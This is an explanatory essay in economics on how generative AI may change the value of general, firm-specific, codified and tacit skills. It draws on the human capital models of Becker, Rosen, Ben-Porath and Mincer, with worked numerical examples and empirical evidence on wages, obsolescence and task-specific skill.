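# Human capital theory and generative AI: does AI replace general and specific human skills or make them more valuable?

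## What is human capital, and why does it matter whether a skill is general or specific?

Human capital is the knowledge and skill that people acquire at a cost and that raise what they can produce and earn. A student nurse pays fees and gives up several years of wages, then draws a nurse's salary for decades. An apprentice welder accepts low pay while learning a trade. Economists treat both as investors because they give up money now to earn more later, as a firm does when it buys a machine. Adam Smith had already counted the useful abilities of a country's inhabitants as part of its capital, but the modern theory dates from around 1960 and owes most to Theodore Schultz, Jacob Mincer and Gary Becker.

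Economists developed the idea of human capital partly to explain economic growth. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) noted that machines and buildings per head had grown too little to explain more than a small part of the rise in American incomes. People's knowledge was an obvious candidate to explain some of the rest. Schultz argued in 1961 that people invest in themselves through schooling, training and health care. Many economists disliked applying the word "capital" to human beings because it recalled slavery. The idea became widely accepted anyway, helped by Becker's 1964 book *Human Capital*, which estimated a substantial return to education.

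Human capital differs from machines in that nobody can sell a skill separately from the person who has it. Employers can only rent it, which is why Rosen (1975), in *Measuring the Obsolescence of Knowledge*, described labour markets as rental markets for knowledge. A lorry owner who expects a better model next year can sell in time, but a translator who expects better software cannot sell their knowledge of French and can only invest again in learning something else.

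Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text and code on request, can now do some of what people spent years learning to do. If a skill loses market value, who bears the loss depends partly on who paid for the training, which in turn depends on how many employers can use the skill.

### Who pays for training

General human capital is skill that is worth as much to other employers as to a worker's current one. Firm-specific human capital is skill that loses value when the worker changes firms. Becker showed that who pays for training depends on which kind of skill it builds.

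Suppose a worker produces 40 thousand a year without training. In the training year, output net of training costs falls to 20 thousand, because the worker spends time learning and colleagues spend time teaching. From then on, the worker produces 60 thousand a year. The training therefore costs 20 thousand and raises output by 20 thousand in each later year.

Suppose the skill is general, like a machinist's. Rival firms will pay the trained worker up to 60, so the current employer must pay 60 too. Since the employer gains nothing after the training, it will not accept a loss during it. The worker bears the whole cost by accepting a training wage of 20 instead of the 40 an untrained job would pay.

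Many economists before Becker had argued that competitive firms would train too few people because rivals would poach them. Becker replied that poaching hurts only a firm that has paid for the training. Nobody can use a skill without the consent of the person who has it, so the worker holds the property right and has the reason to invest. The American armed forces ignored this in the 1950s, paying for much of the training and then paying skilled people less than civilian firms did. They easily found recruits for skilled jobs, but the more useful the new skills were in civilian life, the less often those recruits re-enlisted. Well over 90% of US commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the military.

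Now suppose the skill is useful only inside the firm, so the worker's outside wage stays at 40 after training. Becker quotes the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who described a head clerk whose knowledge of a business and its people may be worthless anywhere else. The clerk's departure could cost the business several times the clerk's salary, though no other firm would pay even half that salary.

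The firm could cover the whole cost of training by paying a wage of 40 throughout. It would lose 20 in the training year and gain 20 a year afterwards. But a worker who earns only the outside wage has little reason to stay, and the firm loses its investment in any worker who quits. The worker could instead cover the cost by accepting a wage of 20 during the training year in return for 60 afterwards, but would go back to earning 40 if dismissed.

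Becker's way out runs in steps. The firm can make resignations rarer by paying trained workers more than 40. The higher wage attracts more would-be trainees than the firm wants, and a lower training wage brings the numbers back into line. The two sides end up sharing both the cost and the return:

$$W_0 = MP'_0 - (1-a)C$$

Here $W_0$ is the training wage, $MP'_0$ is what the worker could have produced without training (40), $C$ is the total cost of training (20), and $a$ is the firm's share of the cost and return. With a general skill, $a$ is zero and the training wage is 20. If the firm and the worker split the cost and return evenly, the wage is 30.

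| Skill, and who pays | Wage in training year | Wage afterwards | Outside wage afterwards | Yearly loss if the job ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, worker pays | 20 | 60 | 60 | none |
| Firm-specific, firm pays | 40 | 40 | 40 | firm loses 20 |
| Firm-specific, worker pays | 20 | 60 | 40 | worker loses 20 |
| Firm-specific, even split | 30 | 50 | 40 | each loses 10 |

The even split is only an illustration. In Becker's account, the shares depend on factors including how strongly resignations respond to wages and how strongly layoffs respond to profits. The example also makes training very profitable, since a one-time cost of 20 returns 20 every year. In long-run equilibrium, competition would reduce the return until its discounted value equaled the cost.

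Sharing also affects job security. In the last row, the worker produces 60 for a wage of 50, so output can drop by 10 before the firm loses money by keeping the worker on. A worker with only general skill produces 60 for a wage of 60, so any drop in output causes a loss. Becker therefore expected fewer layoffs and resignations among people with firm-specific training.

The same arithmetic applies when a technology reduces what a trained worker adds. If the worker's output falls from 60 to 50 and the skill is general, outside offers also fall to 50 and the worker takes the whole loss. If the skill is firm-specific and the worker and firm have split the cost of training, the wage can stay at 50 while the firm loses its margin. Schooling is like general training here, because students pay the fees, forgo earnings while they study, and can take what they learn to any employer. When AI lowers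 the market value of what a degree teaches, the loss therefore falls mainly on the graduate.

Many skills are neither fully general nor fully specific. Carpentry is useful to many firms but mainly in one industry, so trainees pay for it as if it were general and are then partly tied to the trade. The number of employers matters as much as the content of the skill. Becker pointed out that in an isolated company town, all training is specific to the firm. Acemoglu and Pischke extended the theory to imperfect labour markets in *Beyond Becker* (1999). *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) argues that employers might fund general training because the chance to add firm-specific training makes it worthwhile. Becker's result is best read as a benchmark for competitive markets, but it still shows where to look for the loss when a skill's market price falls.

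### The price of a skill and the amount of it

A wage mixes two quantities that a technology can affect separately. Rosen wrote earnings as

$$y = R \times h$$

where $h$ is the amount of knowledge and skill a person has and $R$ is its rental price. This $R$ is the skill price: what the market pays for one more unit of skill.

A worker with 60 units of skill, each priced at 1, earns 60. If the price falls to 0.8, the worker earns 48 with the same skill. If the price stays at 1 but the worker loses 12 units through lack of practice, pay also falls to 48. The pay cut is the same size in both cases, but practice can reverse only the second.

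Human capital can lose value because a worker's skill declines or because the price of that skill falls, and both occur. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, a study of Greek teachers in the *American Economic Review*, comes close to measuring the amount of skill directly. An extra year without formal employment lowered the test scores of a teacher's students by 0.05 standard deviations. Price losses come from outside the worker. Rosen observed that new production methods often make the skills that went with the old ones useless, causing a capital loss for the people who hold them. Rosen called this obsolescence, to distinguish it from depreciation, the loss that comes with age. Rosen's model had a single kind of knowledge, so outdated knowledge counted as fewer units. When each skill has its own price, obsolescence is more naturally treated as a fall in the price of the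 outdated skill.

New discoveries can add to what people already know without making it obsolete. Rosen allowed for this case, in which people with the older knowledge lose only relative to others.

In wage data, economists can easily mistake a change in the amount of human capital workers have for a change in its price. Bowlus and Robinson (2012), in *Human Capital Prices, Productivity, and Growth*, estimated separate series for the two and found that the rising pay advantage of college graduates came more from relative amounts of human capital than from relative prices. A change in the graduate pay gap after the arrival of AI is therefore weak evidence about prices until someone has checked whether the amount of human capital graduates have also changed.

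Skill prices also give exact meanings to two words that people use loosely about AI. AI is a substitute for a skill when more or better AI lowers what that skill earns, and a complement when more or better AI raises it. The test comes from Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, a survey of how employers combine inputs. It rests on the elasticity

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \frac{\partial \ln w_i}{\partial \ln X_j}$$

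which is roughly the percentage change in the price of input $i$ when the quantity of input $j$ rises by one per cent. A negative value makes the two inputs substitutes and a positive one makes them complements. Skilled and unskilled labour may be complements in this sense, for example: a larger number of college graduates then raises the wages of unskilled workers, who become relatively scarcer.

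The everyday sense of "substitute" is different. Macmillan's *Alternative Input Combinations* describes a couple who can grow the same wheat with more tractors and fewer farm workers, which makes the tractor a substitute. A few lines later it calls the tractor a complement, because the worker who drives it produces more. Both descriptions are correct, but neither settles what happens to a farm worker's pay. Similarly, knowing that AI can do a task is not enough to predict what happens to the pay of people who do it now.

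Hamermesh also states that if production has only two inputs and constant returns to scale (doubling both doubles output), more of one input must raise the price of the other, unless the two are perfect substitutes, in which case the price does not change. A model whose only inputs are AI and labour therefore rules out by assumption that more AI lowers the wage. To study which skills lose, an economist has to divide labour into at least two kinds.

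### Codified and tacit knowledge

One useful way to divide human capital is into codified and tacit knowledge. People can write down, teach and store codified knowledge, such as tax rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge is judgment that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) gives the examples of a caseworker who learns which clients need closer follow-up and a negotiator who learns to read a room.

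Becker came close to drawing this distinction in 1962. He remarked that a lecturer can teach price theory in a course, but that a research economist also needed a long apprenticeship because nobody had formally stated the principles for gathering and handling data. He also noticed that people usually learn new industrial skills on the job at first, and that some of the training later moves into schools, as it did with engineering. Codification plausibly contributes to this shift, since schools need material they can teach.

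Rosen argued that codified knowledge pays, even though anyone may read the book, because each learner has to spend money, time and effort to acquire it, and earnings compensate for that. One person's study of accounting leaves just as much accounting for everybody else, but they still have to learn it themselves. A machine that supplies the knowledge at the moment of use lets an employer avoid much of the spending and effort that learning requires. It also weakens Becker's property right, because the employer still needs the accountant's consent to use the accountant's labour, but no longer needs the accountant for every answer that an accountant could give.

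Levy Yeyati and colleagues build their account of generative AI on this point. In their model, AI supplies codified knowledge that adds to the worker's own. Codified knowledge becomes less scarce, so an extra year of schooling raises pay by a smaller percentage. AI can narrow the pay gap between someone with sixteen years of schooling and someone with fourteen without making educated workers less productive, and even while raising their pay. The model also assumes, but does not derive, that tacit judgment complements codified knowledge, in which case the price of tacit judgment rises.

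Codified knowledge can be general or firm-specific, and so can tacit knowledge. Price theory is codified and general, while a firm's manual of internal procedures is codified and firm-specific. The negotiator's skill is tacit, yet many employers would pay for it, whereas the tacit knowledge of Marshall's head clerk may be worth nothing to another firm. Polanyi's distinction between codified and tacit knowledge is a better guide than Becker's to where generative AI might cause a loss, but whether a skill is general or specific determines who bears it.

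### Three hypotheses about AI and skill

One hypothesis is that AI lowers the price of skills that people spent years learning. Another is that AI raises the return to general ability, meaning the capacity to judge well and learn quickly across many kinds of work. General human capital is a broader category, because it also includes narrow knowledge, such as bookkeeping, that is useful to many firms. A third hypothesis is that AI changes which skills are scarce, raising the price of some and lowering the price of others.

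These can all be true at once because people have different mixes of skills. Suppose three workers each have 60 units of skill, and every unit has a price of 1, so each worker earns 60. A recent graduate has 50 units of codified knowledge and 10 of judgment that transfers to new tools. An experienced manager has 20 units of codified knowledge and 40 of transferable judgment. A specialist the same age as the manager has 20 units of codified knowledge and 40 of routines tied to an older technology. Suppose AI then lowers the price of codified knowledge to 0.8 and of the old routines to 0.7, and raises the price of transferable judgment to 1.6. The graduate now earns 56, the manager 80 and the specialist 44.

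The manager and the specialist are the same age and have the same years of experience, but their pay has moved in opposite directions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues allow for this by splitting experience into a part that transfers to the new technology and a part that becomes obsolete. Their measures, years of schooling and years since leaving school, are too coarse to isolate general ability, so the claim that its return is rising needs other evidence. Average pay is also a poor guide, because it is still 60 across the three workers.

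## How do earnings grow over a working life, and what would an AI shock do to them?

The graduate, the manager and the specialist gained or lost within a single year. But a career lasts about forty years, and people respond to a change in pay by changing how much or what they learn. Borjas and Mincer (1976), in *The Distribution of Earnings Profiles in Longitudinal Data*, therefore analyzed the whole stream of lifetime earnings instead of one year's pay. Pay usually climbs quickly in the first decade of work, then more slowly, and levels off in the third or fourth. Human capital theory explains this pattern by when people choose to learn.

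### Why people learn early

*The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (Ben-Porath, 1967) models people who divide a fixed amount of time between earning and learning. Each person's skill is a single stock of general human capital, $K$, which they rent out at the market price. Someone who has 50 units at a price of 1 per unit, and spends a fifth of the year learning, earns 40 and forgoes 10.

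New skill comes from time, from the skill a person already has and from things a person can buy:

$$Q = \beta_0\,(sK)^{\beta_1} D^{\beta_2}$$

Here $Q$ is the skill produced in a year, $s$ is the share of time spent learning, $D$ is purchased inputs ("anything from tuition to vitamin pills", in Ben-Porath's words), and $\beta_0$ measures how efficiently the person learns. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling both learning time and purchased inputs in a given year less than doubles what the person learns. Without this assumption, people would study full-time until some age and then work full-time, and their earnings would jump from zero to their maximum in one step, unlike earnings in real careers.

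In this model, people keep learning until the next unit of skill costs as much as it is worth. The cost doesn't change with age, because more skilled people give up more pay for each hour of study but also learn more in that hour. The skill is worth less to older people, who have fewer years left to earn a return on it, so people learn less as they age. A career starts with full-time study, continues with decades of both working and learning, and ends with no learning on the last day of work.

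Pay rises during the long middle period because skill grows and because people spend a larger share of their time earning rather than learning. Pay therefore grows faster than earning capacity and peaks later. For example, the worker who had 50 units of skill and earned 40 may, some years later, have only 49 units but earn almost 49, having nearly stopped learning.

Ben-Porath assumed that people have a single kind of skill, can borrow freely, know their retirement date and face no uncertainty about future pay. The single-skill assumption matters most for AI, because people in the model then have nothing else to learn when that skill loses value.

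### Jobs that teach

Ben-Porath admitted that workers often learn and produce in the same hour, which makes $s$ hard to observe. Rosen (1972), in *Learning and Experience in the Labor Market*, dealt with this by treating each job as a bundle in which the worker sells the use of existing skills and buys a chance to learn.

Rosen's 1975 chapter on obsolescence, already mentioned for its skill price, writes the bargain as

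$$y = Rh - P(I)$$

where $Rh$ is what the worker's present skill would earn in a job that taught nothing, $I$ is an index of how much the job teaches, and $P(I)$ is the price of that learning. Suppose a young carpenter could earn 40 as a labourer or 28 as an apprentice. The apprentice pays 12 in tuition without ever getting a bill, as in Becker's account of general training.

A career then becomes a sequence of jobs that teach less and less. Rosen's examples were that a management trainee's job teaches more than an executive vice-president's, and an apprentice carpenter's more than a qualified carpenter's. In the 1975 version, learning can stop some years before retirement. Earnings then fall as fast as knowledge loses value, unless rising skill prices make up for it.

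In Rosen's view, beginners who expect AI to soon reduce the value of what they learn will choose jobs that pay more now and teach less. Their starting pay will rise even though their prospects have worsened.

### One equation for schooling and experience

Wage surveys rarely record how much people learn at work. In 1974 Jacob Mincer got round this with an equation that needs only wages, years of schooling and years of work:

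$$\ln W = a + \rho S + bX - cX^2$$

$W$ is the wage, $S$ is years of schooling and $X$ is years of experience. The coefficient $\rho$ is the return to schooling. The return to experience is $b - 2cX$, which declines as experience grows. If $b$ were 0.08 and $c$ were 0.0012, another year of work would raise pay by about 8% at the start of a career, about 3% after twenty years and almost nothing after thirty-three.

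McLaughlin (2020), in *Sherwin Rosen*, sets out a justification for the schooling term. Suppose workers are identical and can all borrow at interest rate $r$. Another year at school delays a person's earnings by a year, so it is worth taking only if it raises pay by at least a proportion $r$. If it raised pay by more, people would enrol until the extra gain disappeared. Log wages then rise in a straight line with schooling, and graduates are no richer over a lifetime than anyone else, since their higher pay only compensates them for waiting. McLaughlin estimates from American survey data for 2017 that an additional year of schooling is associated with about 11.7 log points more pay.

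Mincer assumed that the share of time workers spend learning on the job falls in a straight line over a career. Adding up these shares year by year gives a curve with a squared experience term. Weiss (1976) pointed out in *A Multiplicative Model of Investment in Human Capital* that Mincer assumed this path instead of deriving it from workers' choices.

The equation has no term that combines schooling with experience, so it implies that graduates have the same percentage lead in earnings at 25 as at 55. James Heckman, Lance Lochner and Petra Todd pointed out in 2006 that this assumption fits American census data from 1940 and 1950 fairly well but does not fit data from later decades. They also objected to reading $\rho$ as the rate of return on education, because the equation leaves out tuition and taxes.

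Economists often estimate Mincer's equation from a single year's survey and use the pay of its 55-year-olds to predict what its 25-year-olds will earn in thirty years. This works only if the labour market stays much the same over that time. *Golden Ages*, a comparison of the United States and China, found that it has worked reasonably well in America, where the effect of experience outweighs changes between generations and over time. In China those changes were so large over three decades that the pay of today's older workers is a poor guide to what younger ones will earn. If AI changes skill prices quickly, American surveys will become a poor guide to future earnings too.

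### The graduate lead grows with age

The best evidence against a constant return to schooling comes from following the same people for decades. Deming (2023), in *Why Do Wages Grow Faster for Educated Workers?*, used a survey of 11,406 Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979. Interviewers went back to them every year until 1993 and every other year until 2018, when about 70% were still taking part. Deming found that the wage premium for a college degree rises from 27% at age 25 to 60% at age 55. The premium still rises with age when Deming compares people with similar scores on a cognitive test.

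The survey also records hours worked week by week. Most studies lack this data and measure experience as the number of years since a person left school. Graduates work more hours over their careers, and measuring experience by hours worked shows faster mid-career wage growth than the usual method does.

For graduates, 85 to 90% of wage growth comes from raises within a job, and the rest comes from moving between jobs. Soon after finishing their degrees, graduates move out of administrative and service work into professional occupations. Wage growth also differs by type of job. Deming ranked occupations from least to most repetitive, counting both physical and mental activity. In an occupation a quarter of the way up that ranking, real wages are more than 20% higher after fifteen years in the job. In one three-quarters of the way up, they hardly grow after the fourth year.

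Deming estimates that this early sorting into occupations explains at least half of the growth in the premium. He explains the pattern with an adaptation of Ben-Porath's model, in which returns to learning diminish more slowly in complex jobs, and people who learn quickly both stay in school longer and choose those jobs. In this model, college is partly a way into jobs where people keep learning. People aren't randomly assigned to occupations, so some of the difference between occupations may still come from who enters them. Deming also compares the same person in different jobs, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

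The premium is 60% at age 55 but less than half that at age 25. If AI reduced how much people learn in professional jobs, or made what they learn go out of date sooner, it would shrink the part of the premium that develops later in a career. Wages measured since 2022 can show only the beginning of such an effect. The people in Deming's survey also did most of their learning before generative AI existed, so people graduating now may not earn the same 60% premium.

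### What one more unit of skill is worth

The value of learning depends on how long the skill will last. Suppose a unit of skill earns $w$ a year today, its owner has $n$ years left to work, the interest rate is $r$, and the skill becomes obsolete at rate $d$. After $v$ years the unit earns $w e^{-dv}$. A payment $v$ years away is worth only $e^{-rv}$ of its face value today. Adding up the payments over the rest of the career gives

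$$V(n) = \int_0^n w\,e^{-(r+d)v}\,dv = \frac{w\,\bigl(1-e^{-(r+d)n}\bigr)}{r+d}$$

This is Ben-Porath's formula for the value of a unit of human capital, with obsolescence in place of physical deterioration. The arithmetic is the same whether a person's skill decays or its market price falls, so $d$ can stand for a steady fall in the price of one skill. It can also be negative, for a skill whose price AI raises year after year.

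With $w = 1$ and an interest rate of 5%, the values are:

| Years left to work | Price rises 2% a year | Skill becomes obsolete at 2% a year | Skill becomes obsolete at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23.3 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 17.6 | 11.8 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 5.2 |

A skill that becomes obsolete at 2% a year takes about 35 years to lose half its earning power, compared with about seven years at 10%. Moving from the slower rate to the faster one halves the value of learning for a beginner with 40 working years ahead, but reduces it by only 28% for someone with 10 years left. The beginner loses more because most of their expected return lay far in the future, beyond the older worker's retirement. Beginners also gain more when a skill's price rises. A skill whose price rises by 2% a year is worth 74% more to the beginner than one that becomes obsolete at 2%, but only 20% more to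 the older worker.

Fast obsolescence also changes when people learn. At the slow rate, a unit of new skill is worth nearly twice as much to the beginner as to the worker ten years from retirement. At the fast rate, it is worth only 28% more to the beginner. Faster obsolescence gives everyone less reason to learn, but it also weakens the case for doing most of that learning in youth. A career in a fast-changing field should therefore have a shorter period of heavy study at the start and more relearning later.

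When new skill loses value, current pay rises because people spend less time learning and more time earning. Suppose a beginner has 40 units of skill and spends 30% of the time learning, and so earns 28. If learning uses only the person's own time and $\beta_1$ is one half, halving the value of a new unit of skill halves the amount the person produces, which takes only about a quarter of the time. Learning drops to about 7% of the working year, and pay rises by nearly a third, from 28 to 37. Lifetime earnings still fall, so an economist who looked only at current wages would mistake the loss for a gain.

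In practice the jump would be smaller and slower, because workers usually cannot reduce their learning without changing jobs. But it is one more reason to distrust starting salaries as a measure of how AI affects young workers.

### A price that falls once

AI might instead cause a one-time fall in the price of a skill, which would hurt workers with the most of that skill hardest. The table below compares a single 20% fall in price with a permanent rise in the obsolescence rate from 2% to 10% a year. Amounts are in thousands, each unit of skill earns one thousand a year before the shock, and none of the three workers learns anything new.

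| Worker | Units of skill | Years left | Price falls 20%: pay lost at once, per year | Price falls 20%: lifetime loss | Faster obsolescence: pay lost at once, per year | Faster obsolescence: lifetime loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10 | 40 | 2 | 27 | 0 | 68 |
| Mid-career | 50 | 25 | 10 | 118 | 0 | 265 |
| Near retirement | 60 | 10 | 12 | 86 | 0 | 121 |

A one-time fall in the price of skill causes the biggest immediate pay cut for the worker near retirement. Over a lifetime, the mid-career worker loses more, whether the price falls or skills become obsolete faster, because they have both a large stock of skill and many years left to use it. When the price falls, all three workers lose 20% of the value of their skill. When skills become obsolete faster, the beginner loses 50%, the mid-career worker 45% and the worker near retirement 28%.

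A one-time fall in the price of a skill should lower the wages of everyone who depends on that skill, while faster obsolescence should leave wages unchanged at first but slow their growth. A study that measures only how far wages fell in the year after a new AI model came out can detect the price fall but miss the faster obsolescence.

The two shocks also affect learning differently. In Ben-Porath's model, if the only cost of learning is forgone pay, a permanent fall in the price of skill leaves the amount of learning unchanged. If the price falls by 20%, the skill will earn 20% less, but an hour spent acquiring it also costs 20% less in forgone pay. Weiss found the same in a different model, where women would invest exactly as men do even if discrimination halved the price of women's human capital at every level of skill.

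When learning requires tuition, a fall in the price of skill reduces the return to learning by more than the cost, because fees do not fall along with wages. In Ben-Porath's formula, with $\beta_1$ at 0.5 and $\beta_2$ at 0.1, a 20% fall in the price of skill reduces learning by about 5%. Expecting the price to keep falling can also discourage learning, because people give up today's wages to study and earn the return at lower future wages. The expected fall then has the same effect as obsolescence. A rise in pay that people expect to be brief also discourages learning, since it raises the cost of an hour's study now and adds little to the return.

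All of this assumes there is only one skill to learn. With several, a fall in the price of an old skill makes it cheaper to learn a new one. Suppose the worker near retirement could spend a year acquiring 10 units of a new skill that earns one thousand per unit and becomes obsolete at 10% a year. With ten years left afterwards, those units are worth 52 thousand. Before the price fall, the year of study would have cost 60 thousand in lost pay, so retraining would not have been worthwhile. After it, the year costs 48 thousand, and retraining brings a small gain. The beginner gains much more, giving up 8 thousand for units worth 67 thousand. Real retraining is harder than this, particularly if people learn more slowly as they age, which Rosen thought possible.

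### How obsolescence flattens earnings

Ben-Porath measured learning in absolute amounts, so a unit of skill costs the same whoever acquires it. In Weiss's model, jobs instead offer different percentage growth in earning capacity, and faster growth costs a larger share of current pay. This percentage form suits wage data because economists nearly always work with percentage changes in pay. Weiss credited it to a 1975 paper by Rosen, who published *A Theory of Life Earnings* in 1976.

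Weiss's worker goes through three periods. The first is full-time school with no earnings. In the second, the worker learns on the job and pay grows at a constant percentage rate. In the last the worker stops learning and pay falls at the rate $d$. Growth in the middle period is

$$\frac{\dot Y}{Y} = -d + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha} - r - d\right)$$

where $\beta$ measures how efficiently people learn at work and $\alpha$, between zero and one, governs how the cost of faster growth increases. The rate $d$ appears twice. Obsolescence eats directly into the skill that people have, and it also makes them invest less in replacing it. With $\alpha$ at one half, $\beta$ at 6% and interest at 5%, pay grows by 3% a year when $d$ is 2%. When $d$ rises to 3%, pay grows by only 1%. One percentage point of obsolescence has cost two points of wage growth.

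In Weiss's model, a shorter career reduces schooling but does not change the slope of earnings. A higher interest rate reduces schooling, flattens the slope and makes earnings peak earlier. So if AI led people to expect fewer years of work, without changing how fast skills go out of date, the model would predict less education and lower pay at every age, but the same percentage growth from year to year.

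Rosen estimated $d$ from the earnings of white American men in the 1960 census. The estimates suggested that knowledge lost at least 10% of its value a year for college graduates and at least 15% for high-school graduates. At those rates, knowledge would lose half its value within 6.6 years for college graduates and 4.3 years for high-school graduates. Rosen thought this implausibly fast and presented the figures as tentative. They combine obsolescence with ageing, and they depend on convenient assumptions about the cost of learning.

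People whose knowledge goes out of date quickly but who learn efficiently can have the same pay history as people whose knowledge lasts but who learn slowly. Earnings alone can't distinguish the two groups, so researchers also have to observe skills going out of date.

### Fast-changing jobs

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, did this with job advertisements. "Specific" skills here are those tied to one generation of technology, such as knowledge of a programming language that employers later drop. The study used about 22.7 million advertisements from 2007 and 2019, which named some 15,000 different skills. The data came from Burning Glass Technologies, a firm that collects vacancies from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites.

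They counted a skill as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had vanished, or become a fifth as common, by 2019. A new skill had to appear at least 1,000 times in 2019 and have been absent or a twentieth as common in 2007. They compared advertisements for the same occupation by the same employer in the same city, to avoid mistaking a different mix of vacancies for a change in the work. Skills turned over fastest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The share of STEM advertisements that asked for machine learning or artificial intelligence rose from 3.9% to 20.4%.

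Deming and Noray then identified which degree subjects lead to fast-changing jobs and used large American surveys from 2009 to 2017 to compare graduates' earnings by age. Earnings grew quickly for graduates in every field, but computer science, engineering and business graduates had their biggest lead over other graduates at the start of their careers, and it shrank rapidly.

In their model, people get better at a task by doing it, and they have to learn each new task from scratch. Another year of experience adds less in a job that changes quickly than in one that changes slowly, because part of the year's learning replaces skills that the last change made obsolete.

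The pattern of who leaves fits this explanation. Graduates of applied subjects leave fast-changing occupations as they gain experience, and those with the highest aptitude scores leave sooner. A worker who scores one standard deviation above average is 5 percentage points more likely than an average scorer to be in a STEM job at 24, but no more likely by 40. Able people learn fast in any job, so they gain most from jobs where the skills they learn stay useful and accumulate. People might also leave for simpler reasons, because these jobs suit the young or lead to promotion into management, but those reasons alone would not explain why pay grows more slowly where skills change faster.

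The surveys compare people of different ages, so they run the risk that Heckman, Lochner and Todd described, since a computer science graduate of 50 took a different degree from one of 23. However, Deming and Noray found similar patterns in several data sets, and evidence from the computer revolution of the 1980s is consistent with them. Old newspaper advertisements show that STEM jobs changed unusually fast in that period, and young STEM workers earned relatively high pay. *On the effects of schooling vintage on experience-earnings profiles* reached the related conclusion, from Israel's 1983 census, that out-of-date schooling affected earnings more in high-technology industries than in others.

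This is compatible with Deming's growing college premium. Graduates' earnings pull away from everyone else's partly because graduates keep learning in professional jobs. Among graduates, those in the fastest-changing professional jobs lose some of that advantage because what they have learned goes out of date. An engineer's earnings can therefore grow faster than a shop assistant's for thirty years but more slowly than a history graduate's.

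Generative AI could make skills go out of date faster for accountants, lawyers and others whose skills used to last, as already happens to engineers. This would not show up in their starting pay. The STEM evidence also suggests that the harm should not be overstated, since STEM degrees still pay well over a lifetime, though less well than a comparison of starting salaries implies.

### When AI takes part of a skill's use

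The value of a unit of skill also depends on how many hours a year a person uses it. Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, bases an argument for specialisation on this. Learning a skill takes the same investment whether a person then uses it every day or once a month, so the return on the training rises with use. Two people with identical talents therefore do better if each learns one trade and they exchange what they produce than if both learn both trades and use each skill only half the time.

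Suppose training as a tax specialist costs 100 thousand, and the skill earns 10 thousand a year when used all week. With 40 years of work ahead, an interest rate of 5% and the skill losing 2% of its value a year to obsolescence, the skill is worth 134 thousand, so training pays. If AI takes over 40% of the work and no other work replaces it, the skill is worth 80 thousand, and training no longer pays for a beginner. A specialist with ten years left, who has already paid for the training, loses 29 thousand but carries on because the remaining work still pays more than no work.

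A partial loss of use can therefore stop all new entry into a trade while causing few of those already in it to leave. In this example, training breaks even at about 75% use. As older specialists retire and nobody replaces them, the price of their skill should rise. It would have to rise by about 24% for training to pay again at the lower level of use.

However, workers may be able to fill the time AI frees with other work. A solicitor might spend half the week drafting contracts and half advising clients. If AI does the drafting and enough clients want advice, the solicitor can advise all week, and the advising skill earns twice as much from the same training. AI has then made the drafting skill nearly worthless and strengthened the case for specialising in advice. If too few clients want advice, the solicitor has half the week empty, and neither skill earns enough to justify the cost of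 learning it.

AI also gives customers an alternative to the specialist. A builder who needs a contract checked only twice a year has no reason to study law. Instead, the builder pays a lawyer, who can spread the cost of a legal education over hundreds of such customers. If AI can check the contract, the builder no longer has to help cover that cost, and the lawyer loses two of the small jobs that kept the skill in use.

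## What are skills specific to, and who loses when AI changes the tasks of a job?

The solicitor who switched from drafting to advising lost the value of a skill without changing firm or occupation. Becker's idea of firm-specific skill does not cover this loss, because it concerns what workers lose when they leave a firm. Economists have since measured how much pay depends on staying with one firm, in one occupation or with one set of tasks. Over time, they have attributed less of this effect to the firm and more to the occupation and its tasks.

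### From the firm to the task

If workers learn firm-specific skills, their pay should rise with years at the same employer, even after accounting for their total work experience. Raw data show this pattern, but people who land a good job tend to stay in it, so long-serving workers may earn more because they found a good employer rather than because they learned firm-specific skills. Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko addressed this problem in 1987 using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that has followed the same families since 1968. They used the difference between a man's seniority in a given year and his average seniority over that job. How well the job suited him was the same throughout, so it could not explain pay differences linked to this measure. They found that ten years with an employer added less than 10% to pay, and that most wage growth came from general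 experience and from moving to better jobs.

Robert Topel used the same survey in 1991 and reached the opposite conclusion. Pay growth within a job combines a return to experience with a return to seniority. Topel estimated the return to experience by comparing the starting pay of men who began new jobs after different amounts of earlier work, then subtracted it from pay growth within a job. This left a return to seniority of more than 25% for ten years with one employer. Altonji and Nicolas Williams reexamined both studies in 2005 and estimated that return at about 11%.

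Wages measure skill only indirectly, since a firm may raise pay with seniority just to discourage people from leaving. In a 2006 study, Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano instead measured the performance of heart surgeons, many of whom operate at more than one hospital. They examined 38,577 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals, adjusting death rates for how ill the patients were. Each extra operation that a surgeon had recently done at a hospital lowered the risk of death there by about 1% in relative terms, while operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. Part of this seemingly general skill was therefore firm-specific, perhaps because surgeons get to know a particular team and its equipment.

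In 2009, Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii used the American family survey again, this time to include experience in an occupation. They found that five years in an occupation was associated with 12 to 20% higher pay. After accounting for this, years with the employer or in the industry mattered little for pay. A truck driver therefore keeps most of the value of their experience when they change employers, but not when they become a cook.

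Some changes of occupation cause much smaller losses than others. Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg (2010) combined German employment records with surveys of tasks at work to measure how much the tasks of any two occupations differed. People mostly moved to occupations with similar tasks, and increasingly so as they gained experience. Task-specific skill accounted for up to 52% of wage growth.

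These estimates overlap, so they can't be added up. When people stay in the same job, their years in the firm, in the occupation and with the tasks all rise together, so if a study leaves one out, its effect shows up in the estimates for the others. The evidence on surgeons also shows that firm-specific skill can matter a lot in one occupation even if it explains little of the average wage. But the German result is the most useful one here because AI changes particular tasks. If much of what people learn is specific to tasks, they can lose the value of those skills while staying in the same job.

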